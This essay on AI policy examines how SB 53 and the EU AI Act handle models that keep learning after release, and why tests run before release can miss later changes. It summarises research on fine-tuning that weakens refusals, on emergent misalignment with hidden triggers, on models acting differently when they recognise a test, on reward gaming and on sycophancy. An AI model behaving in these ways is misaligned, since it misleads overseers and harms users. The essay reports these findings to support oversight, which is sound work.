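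This applies to full copies of the weights. Adapters are small enough to avoid much of the cost, if they can hold what the customer wants the model to learn. Where they can't, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that the first uses will be updates, such as recent news, that a provider computes once and shares among many people. It also says that a company might pay for its own version, trained on its code and internal documents, if the result could replace engineers who cost more than $200,000 a year.

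Pooled updates avoid the problem because everyone still uses the same weights. Pooling is therefore the cheapest way to give ordinary users a model that learns from experience, although Patel thinks that merging lessons from many copies will be technically harder than updating one. It also carries the widest risk, because a malicious user who planted a hidden instruction in the shared model would affect everyone who used it. Patel says he knows of little research on how to keep a constantly changing model safe from such attacks.

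## Whether learning after release counts as training compute

Premise 3 of the argument for a gap is that capability gained after release does not count towards the compute threshold, or counts only late. California's law and the European Commission's guidelines both count the compute used in later training by a model's own developer, so neither supports the claim that such learning never counts. But a system can learn a great deal in use with very little compute. Applying either rule also requires knowing who did the training, which is simple when one company trains a model and freezes it, but much harder when customers and users train it too.

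### California's wording

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. The law sets no time limit or minimum size for these additions. A developer might argue that the word "other" means fine-tuning must also be material to count, but a long series of small updates would eventually meet that test. A company that retrains its model daily on user feedback should therefore add each day's compute to the total.

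A user who trains a private copy does not add to the original developer's total, because the developer did not apply the change. The law is less clear when one company builds on another's model, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The definition of a frontier model includes the original training run without specifying who carried it out, so Moonshot's compute would count toward Cursor's total. But a company is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold, and Cursor did not use Moonshot's compute. On that reading, a company could give another firm's frontier model a little extra training and release the result without having any duties under the law.

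California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed this with a category called "covered model derivative". According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it included copies of a covered model that had too little fine-tuning to count as covered models themselves. SB 53 has no such category.

If a developer plans from the start to keep training a model until the total passes 10^26 operations, it arguably has duties from the first day under the phrase "intends to use". But a company that plans only to keep improving its model for as long as people use it has no particular total in mind, and could plausibly deny that it intends to pass 10^26.

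### The Commission's reading of the AI Act

Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the AI Act's articles, describes cumulative training compute as including compute used to improve the model "prior to deployment". A developer could cite those words to exclude all compute it uses after release.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular any that changes its weights. A developer whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP should monitor its compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total reaches that threshold. The Commission treats every version that a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release, so the compute used for daily updates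 is added to a single total.

The guidelines date from 18 July 2025 and appear to be the version still in force. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives them 2026 dates but describes the same 10^23 criterion, so the year is probably a mistake. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

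Treating all versions as one model may, as a side effect, give new versions more time to comply. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027, and the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk acknowledges that this grace period may cover a version released today if it comes from an old enough pre-training run. The Commission chose to treat versions as one model because it is hard to tell a minor update from a new model, which would be even harder with a model that changes every day.

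The Commission also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data that the developer then discards. This could matter a great deal for models that learn from use. When Cursor trains Composer on users' sessions, the training data includes text that the model generated. If that text counts as synthetic data, the compute used to answer customers counts too.

Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it. Suppose a model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and its developer uses 10^22 FLOP a day to update it. If only the updates count, the model reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 600 days. If generating the answers it trains on also counts, it reaches the threshold after 450 days. If the developer trains on one answer in ten but has to count all ten, it takes about 138 days. The guidelines do not address whether ordinary answers to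 customers are synthetic data.

### The one-third rule

Different rules apply when a company modifies a model that someone else developed. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act does not settle who is then responsible. The Commission considers the modifier the "provider" of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

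If a company modifying a model cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the duties for that category, including notification. For other models, its documentation only has to cover the modification.

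The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more compute. A fixed threshold would cover small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones. The European Commission accepts that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

Some evidence suggests that a third is too high. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raised a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once the fine-tuning used 14.4 per cent of the original compute. They recommended that the United States start counting fine-tuning at 15 per cent. A 2 per cent gain in general performance is modest, but they also show that fine-tuning with less than a tenth of the original compute can greatly improve a model at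 narrow tasks, such as mathematics. That result is more troubling for a regulator worried about a few specific abilities.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* makes a similar objection, that some modifications change a model's behaviour and risks without much compute. It adds that the one-third test is only indicative, and that the overriding question is whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission could therefore hold a company responsible for a cheap but dangerous modification. To do so it would need evidence of what the modified model can do, which the compute figure was meant to make unnecessary.

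### From 600 days to 1,600 years

Suppose a model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its developer then updates it every day. The time it takes to reach a compute threshold is

days = (threshold − original compute) / daily compute

With updates of 10^23 FLOP a day, the model reaches California's threshold after (10^26 − 4 × 10^25) / 10^23 = 600 days. If a different company performs the updates, its updates pass a third of the original compute, about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, after 133 days. Under the 15 per cent rule that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed, they would reach the threshold after 60 days.

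The table shows how these times change with update size. The token counts are for a model with 400 billion parameters and come from the rule of thumb for training compute.

| Compute for updates, per day | Training tokens per day | Time to reach 10^26 in total | Time to pass a third of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 42 billion | 600 days | 133 days |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 billion | 16 years | 3.7 years |
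| 10^20 FLOP | 42 million | 1,600 years | 365 years |

Cursor collects billions of tokens in each five-hour cycle. If it trained a model of this size on all of them, its updates would fall roughly between the top two rows of the table. Heavy central updates can therefore reach the threshold, but only after the model has been in use for at least a year and a half.

The bottom row is the greater problem for the law. At 42 million tokens a day, a system would take in as much language every five days as a person does by adulthood, but would take 1,600 years to reach California's compute threshold. It would take that long whether the system learned nothing from the material or became an expert hacker.

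In this example, the fallback figure in the one-third rule has the odd effect of making a company a provider sooner if it cannot find out the original compute. With updates using 10^23 FLOP a day, it becomes a provider after 33 days rather than 133, because a third of the 10^25 fallback is only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The guidelines also do not explain how to treat a series of updates, as they refer to the compute used for "the modification". If a year of daily training counts as one modification, the company in the example becomes a provider in its fifth month. If each day's training counts separately, the company never becomes a provider, because each day uses a quarter of one per cent of the original compute. The Commission adds up a developer's own updates over the model's life, which suggests it would do the same for other companies' updates, but it has not committed to this.

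### Five cases

The table sets out how the two sets of rules treat learning in five situations.

| Case | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates a shared model every day | Covered | Covered, though recital 111 leaves room for dispute |
| A customer has a private copy that learns | Unclear | Unclear |
| A user updates an open-weight model at home | Left out | Left out |
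| A system learns only through notes | Left out | Left out |
| A model learns while in use only inside its developer | Covered | Probably covered above 10^25 FLOP; below that, it depends on the use |

**Central updates.** In California, the first update after total compute passes 10^26 gives users a frontier model for the first time, so the developer should publish a report on it. After that, the developer must publish a new report only for a "substantially modified version". It largely decides when a series of small changes amounts to a substantial modification, though a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides. In the EU, the example model was above 10^25 from the start, so its developer already has to assess risks throughout the model's life. Later compute matters there only for models that start below the threshold.

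A customer may supply the data for a private copy of a model while the developer trains that copy on its own servers. Under SB 53, the developer then seems to be the one modifying the model. The Commission decides case by case and treats control of the weights as an important factor.

Even if the developer is responsible, it isn't clear how to add up the compute. Suppose a thousand customers each have a copy that learns at 10^20 FLOP a day. If the copies count as one model, its total grows by 10^23 FLOP a day, although each copy receives only a thousandth of that training. If each copy has its own total, none will approach a threshold. But if the developer later merges the copies' weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train all of them.

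A customer that trains the copy on its own servers falls under the one-third rule instead. Even if it meets that threshold, it becomes a provider only if it places the modified model on the market, and many customers will use the model only in-house.

A user who keeps training an open-weight model at home on one H100 chip, running at 40 per cent of its peak, would perform about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Reaching a third of 4 × 10^25 operations would take more than a thousand years. The user would also fall short of California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the original developer did not apply the changes. If the original model was above that threshold, its developer must still report critical incidents involving "its frontier models", but the law does not specify whether an altered copy on someone else's computer counts as one of them.

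When an AI system writes or rereads saved notes, that is inference and changes no weights. To count this compute under SB 53, a regulator would have to call the notes a material modification that the developer applied to the model, which is hard to justify when the system wrote them itself. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that may adapt after deployment, but its compute threshold applies to the model, and saved notes are part of the system around the model.

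Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that compute thresholds take inference into account. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of inference can cut the training compute needed by about 99 per cent. Such a rule would catch a system that uses a lot of inference on each answer. It would be less effective for a system that has written itself good instructions, because these can reduce the compute needed for later answers. The EU can still designate the underlying model on other grounds, and the Service Desk lists autonomy and tool use among the factors that can be decisive.

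**Internal use.** SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer do not depend on release, so training counts even if nobody outside the company uses the model. Only the requirement to publish a report depends on release.

The EU's rules apply to models on the market. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Other internal uses are exempt, but the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

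The Hugging Face break-in made this a practical question. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role" in the incident. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. OpenAI could reply that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. It is for the courts to decide whether that exclusion can cover a model that a company uses for months in its daily work. If the Act applies to the model, recital 111 supports counting its learning as training compute, because an unreleased model's learning takes place "prior to deployment".

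### As many models as users

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that learning after release raises a bigger problem than how to count compute. If each person's use changes the model, there will be at least as many models as users, and the compute used before release will be a poor guide to what any one model can do. He thinks this could end regulation that selects individual models. He acknowledges that this is speculative and that learning in use may turn out to be little more than a better memory.

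He is also concerned about who controls the changes. The companies that develop leading models now know the most about them and decide what they can do, which makes them the obvious parties to regulate. If models learn in use, some of that control would pass to people who cannot test a model and may not notice that it has changed.

In his example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent uses the product every day. Through that use, the model gradually learns to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but did not intend it and had little means of detecting it. The developer has the expertise but released a model that did not discriminate. The software company chose to adapt a general tool to an industry with its own well-known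 risks. A court could find reasons to hold any of the three liable or to excuse them.

A user who deliberately trains a model to break the law should be held responsible, so these cases look easier. But Wilf-Townsend notes that the user may be hard to find or unable to pay for the damage. A court would then have to decide how responsible the developer is for supplying a model that users could change in that way.

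Much of this depends on where the copies run, which he leaves open. If developers keep hosting every copy, they hold the weights, run the updates and can restore an earlier version. The developer in his example could repeat its discrimination tests on the agent's copy after each update and reject any update that failed. One company might then control a million models, and its main difficulty would be the cost of testing them. The cost of running separate copies may also limit their number.

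Hosting would not answer every part of Wilf-Townsend's argument. The developer may know little about insurance, and its contract may prevent it from reading the agent's files. Wilf-Townsend also warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies could invade users' privacy. The software company knows better which kinds of discrimination to test for, which is a reason to divide liability between it and the developer. The developer would be liable for updates it failed to test, and the software company for tests it failed to request. The agent would be liable only for what an ordinary user could have noticed.

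His argument is much stronger for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see or reverse what happens to a copy on someone else's machine. The Commission's reason for the one-third rule is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The developer may be no better able to foresee the effect of a small modification by a stranger, but below one third the Commission normally gives the stranger no duties as a provider.

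## Why tests before release can stop describing the system

A test before release shows what a model did with the tools, time and instructions its testers gave it. Premise 4 of the argument for a gap is that these results stop describing a system that keeps changing in use. The results can also mislead when the model hasn't changed, because users may get more out of the same weights than the testers did. A developer can reduce that error by testing more thoroughly before release. More thorough testing is not enough if the system itself changes, because the version people will use does not exist yet.

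Elicitation is the attempt to get a model's best performance in a test by using prompts, tools, fine-tuning or extra inference compute. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe three kinds of improvement that elicitation can miss. They call them "non-model gains" because they don't come from a better base model. Inference gain comes from letting the model compute for longer on each task. Systems gain comes from additions such as tools, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Asset gain comes from data or equipment that the testers did not have, such as classified files.

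### Larger inference budgets

A model can use extra inference compute for one long attempt or for many attempts that it then compares or combines. Goemans and colleagues report that one method of combining attempts let Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which is generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

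Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites an estimate that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. If every further tenfold increase brought the same benefit, then

equivalent increase in training compute = r^(log10 m)

Here m is the factor by which inference grows, and r is between 3 and 10. With 10,000 times the inference, the result is r^4, or between 81 and 10,000. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then perform like one trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP. Ord's example, in which such a model matches one trained with 10^27 FLOP, is within that range. At the low end, the model would not quite match one trained at California's threshold.

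The formula probably overstates the benefit of extra inference compute at such large multiples. Ord notes that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past a plateau takes substantial research and engineering. But companies are making progress on this, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Few companies could afford to give every user that much compute, but someone who wants a few answers about a chemical or biological weapon needs it for only a few tasks.

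Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. Models trained with the most compute also benefit from extra inference, so they are still likely to be the most capable. He also notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, requires them to take inference compute into account.

DeepSeek-R1 has already combined low training compute with long reasoning. *The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, reports that R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Part of R1's ability came from training it to reason, so the comparison does not show what extra inference achieves by itself.

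The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with much more inference compute than testers normally allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
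| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The models' results varied widely around these averages, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when the test program marked each answer right or wrong, and 8.3 points when it did not. Even without this feedback, a run counted as a success if any submitted answer was correct, although a real user might not know which answer to believe.

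Hackers have an easier time because they can usually see whether an attack has worked. McFadyen and colleagues also used results from 71 hacking exercises, on which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a frontier model can complete at least 80 per cent of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

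AISI knew that its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens understated what models can do. It kept the limit because models succeeded so often without one that AISI could not calculate a maximum task length.

For hacking, at least, testers can fix much of this problem cheaply by raising token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. About 8 per cent of the tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have missed them. But the results will still become outdated as tokens get cheaper and more users can afford budgets that the testers never tried.

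Extra inference may matter less for biological weapons, though none of these benchmarks tests this. AISI finds that it helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and little where feedback is weak. Someone trying to make a pathogen would need a laboratory to check many of the model's answers.

### Tools, teams of models and restricted data

A scaffold is software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and passes the results of one step to the next. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of this kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. A model developer built Big Sleep, but outsiders can also build scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025.

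Some scaffolds divide a job among several copies of a model. One copy might plan an attack while others search for weaknesses and test them. Copies can also collude or fail to coordinate in ways that a test of a single copy cannot show.

Caparelli Piochi imagines a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the compute threshold. By itself and with a standard budget, the model scores below the level testers consider dangerous. But with web access and the ability to run code, it can map a target, try one attack after another and look up newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Some of that information may not have existed when the developer ran its tests.

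A good scaffold takes skill to design, but it costs far less than pre-training, and other people can copy it freely once they know how it works. The developer therefore can't try every scaffold that its customers will invent. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose "models" could become a poor fit as systems and agents built on those models became significant sources of risk.

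The effects of restricted data and equipment are even harder to test. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. A military laboratory might get a similar gain from secret weapons research, but neither the developer nor an outside tester could measure it without access to that research. Few organisations have such material, so the test results would still describe what most users could do.

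Nobody can try every way of using a model, so developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get it to do in a given time, rather than what its absolute limit is. The answer holds only while the assumed budget, tools and skills are realistic.

### Whether the base model sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the software around a model doesn't change the risk much, because a weak model stays weak regardless. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier.

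AISI's results support the objection. AISI gave each model 10 million tokens to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The number of steps completed therefore rose nearly sixfold in 18 months through better models, while raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased it by at most 59 per cent. With a 59 per cent increase, GPT-4o would complete fewer than three steps on average.

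But newer models also make better use of large budgets, so the shortfall in a low-budget test can grow as models improve. The objection mainly shows which model is stronger, whereas a regulator needs to know whether a particular model is dangerous. To rely on the objection, a developer would have to show that its model remains below the dangerous level with the largest budget and best scaffold an attacker is likely to have. Goemans and colleagues accept that the strongest systems may always need the strongest models, but reply that more people will be able to do dangerous things as the weaker, widely available models improve.

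### A coding assistant that keeps learning

Drift is the difference that builds up between the system testers examined and the system in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates drift with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

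Over six months, CodeBot works with security researchers who have good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and it learns more about how to exploit vulnerabilities. Other users object when it refuses a request. Most of these users have legitimate requests, so CodeBot learns that an objection usually means it should have helped, and it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and answer them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users. Nobody has attacked CodeBot or intended any of these changes.

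Learning after release can overwrite a model's refusals, just as it can overwrite any other ability. Restoring an earlier copy of the model would undo the damage, but only once someone has noticed it.

In January 2026 the essay said that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still some way off. Cursor's Composer, whose weights the company updates as often as every five hours, is already close to CodeBot in design, but Cursor has reported only small improvements in Composer's work and no growth in its knowledge of exploits. Models can recognize tests without learning in use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that this was becoming more common in models generally. Researchers have tested weaker refusals more thoroughly than any other part of the story, mainly by fine-tuning models on purpose.

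### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five sets of harmless data, producing 138 new versions. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

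The type of data made a large difference. Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, weakened refusals in all 21 adapters trained on it for the seven main models, typically by 22 points. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not weaken them. For example, Llama-3.1-8B began to explain how to rob a bank after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after training on 1,600 mathematics problems.

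A compute rule would not cover training on this scale. Even if each example had 1,000 tokens, the rule of thumb gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.6 × 10^6), or about 8 × 10^16 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP guideline for general-purpose models. On compute alone, the training would fall even further below the Commission's one-third threshold for modified models.

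In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after only 25 of the 200 training steps. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the result by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a test of one version is an imperfect guide to another made the same way.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models had lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the new versions. The probe separated the two kinds of request as well as before when applied to activity at the end of the user's request. Just before the answer began, harmful requests looked more like harmless ones, especially in the models that complied most. The new versions could still recognize harmful requests,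 but they refused less often.

This affects which test results are out of date. Llama-3.1-8B presumably contained information about robbing banks before the extra training, so an earlier test for that information would still be accurate, but an earlier test of whether the model gives it to the public would not.

Developers also cannot rely on choosing the right kind of data to keep a model safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B. Cao and colleagues found no such weakening with the same model and data, which suggests that details of the training procedure matter too.

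### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also cause harmful behaviour that nobody asks for. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50 per cent.

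Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same flawed code did not have it either when the user had asked for that code, for instance to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore think the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to reveal, and they call it emergent misalignment.

In one variation, a model misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message, so a test without the trigger would have found nothing wrong. In another, models gave more misaligned answers when the researchers asked for answers formatted as code, which resembled the training data. A test that didn't use that format would have found less misalignment.

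The largest replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models twice each, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. They note that Betley's team had picked its main questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the misalignment rate in the original study was 6 per cent.

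They also found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the misalignment while keeping 93 per cent of the task learning on average. Betley and colleagues had expected early stopping not to work, based on experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model. The newer result covers more models and is better evidence that careful developers can often avoid the effect.

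Other work suggests that the effect of further training on alignment is hard to predict. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, repeated training could make the model misaligned and then aligned again. The reason narrow training has such broad effects is still disputed, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures the resulting misalignment separately from weakened refusals.

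Few developers would choose to train on hidden security flaws, but Betley and colleagues cite work in which learning to cheat on tasks had a similar effect. Composer learned to game its rewards in real use, but its developers do not report any wider misbehaviour. The connection is a reason to test for wider misbehaviour, though there is no evidence yet that gaming rewards has led to it in a product.

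### Evidence from learning in use

The experiments on refusals and emergent misalignment all used deliberate fine-tuning. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to learning during use. Its agents carried out harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and saved lessons as text, with no change to their weights. At each step of a new task, they consulted up to three of these lessons.

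The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 50 per cent, up from 37, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23 per cent, up from 17. Unsafe behaviour increased in all seven models on all three benchmarks. Extra instructions of the same length left the figures at 38 and 17 per cent, so longer inputs did not cause the increase.

Zhao and colleagues explain that the lessons cover how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. The agents became less safe as they consulted more lessons. When they also saved examples of refusing harmful tasks, they became safer but began to refuse harmless tasks too.

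The decline can be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes agents whose behaviour changed abruptly after particular incidents entered their memory. Tests run at regular intervals could miss such a change until the next test.

In the clearest case from a public product, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 using, among other things, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users gave its answers. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its tests before launch had "generally looked good". In his view, the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and trials with users over the doubts of people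 who had tried the model.

This was a single update to the whole model, and the developer made several changes in it at once. It is still good evidence that learning from users can change a model's behaviour in ways the developer's tests miss. Neither this case nor Composer's shows a released system acquiring a dangerous ability.

### Whether small updates matter

Many updates will change nothing that a safety regulator cares about. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, 54 of the 138 fine-tuned versions kept their refusals, and most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained never became consistently misaligned. Composer's small gains aren't evidence that it is becoming an expert hacker.

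To rely on this, a developer would need evidence about the particular behaviour. Knowing that an update used little compute is not enough, since 1,600 ordinary examples changed how Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about robbing a bank. The developer would also need to measure the total change over many updates. If each update made a model 0.1 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests, testing any one update would not detect the difference, but 200 updates could add 20 points.

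Even two versions of the same model can differ in capability. AISI tested two versions of an Anthropic model, both called Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, the earlier version succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated cyberattack, while the later one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulations. The source of the improvement is unclear, and there is no sign that it came from use. But anyone relying on the first results would have underestimated the later version.

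### Testing each version before release

A developer that updates a central model can test every new version before anyone uses it, as Cursor already does with Composer. If the system might learn from the tests, the developer can run them on a copy with learning switched off.

Running AISI's 71 hacking exercises five times each, at $10 a run, would cost about $3,550. A company that released a new version every five hours and tested each one would pay around $17,000 a day, or $6.2 million a year. That is affordable for a large developer but less so for a start-up, and tests for other dangers would add to the cost.

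It is harder to show that the tests look for the right things. Cursor's tests guard against worse coding, which is different from checking whether a new version would help a criminal. OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and released it anyway. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, stopping training early produced a version of the large model Qwen3-235B that passed the ordinary test for misalignment, but it did about as badly as the fully trained version under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

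Testing each version of the model also misses what a system learns through notes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a developer that kept testing GPT-4o without the saved lessons would have kept recording 37 per cent, even after agents using those lessons had reached 50 per cent.

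## Triggers based on measured capability

Laws can also use test results to define which systems they cover. Under a capability trigger, duties begin when a developer or regulator shows, or the law presumes, that a system has a given ability, however little compute went into it. A small model that could break into company networks would come under the same rules as a large one with that ability.

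Legislators can write such a trigger in three ways. They can name a test and a score, such as 70 per cent on a set of exam questions. They can name a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and let testers decide what evidence proves it. Or they can cover every model that comes close to the best models of the day. A score is easy to check but may be out of date within months. A named ability stays relevant for as long as the danger does, though experts may disagree about whether a model has it. A comparison with the best models adjusts automatically as they improve, but it stops covering a model once the best models are far enough ahead, even if that model is as dangerous as before.

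### High-impact capabilities in the EU

Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it expects the required level to change as models improve. How close a model must come to the most advanced ones is unsettled. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is based on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies will have systemic-risk duties.

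Read literally, Article 51 already covers a model trained with 10^24 FLOP if it is as capable as the most advanced models. But the Act leaves it to the Commission to specify the tests for capability in delegated acts. Until the Commission does so, the guidelines require a developer to notify it only if a model crosses the compute threshold, or if the developer makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The developer of a small but very capable model could therefore have systemic-risk duties without having to notify the Commission, and without an official test to show that it has them.

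Article 52 lets the Commission designate such a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results and its number of users. Under test results, the annex lists the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". The last of these fits a system like Sutskever's "15-year-old", which might know little at release but learn quickly afterwards. The Commission could count the speed of learning as evidence, but it would still have to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the leading models.

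A model's reach can also count. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A popular model could fall into the category without matching the best models on any test.

A developer above 10^25 FLOP that argues its model is too weak to regulate must meet the duties while the Commission considers the argument. If the model is indeed too weak, a slow decision wastes the developer's time and money. Delay benefits the developer of a strong model below the threshold, because a developer that the Commission designates under Annex XIII has the duties only from the day it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons.

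The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the category. This is sensible, because ordinary fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's refusals. A developer can still use its safeguards to meet its duties.

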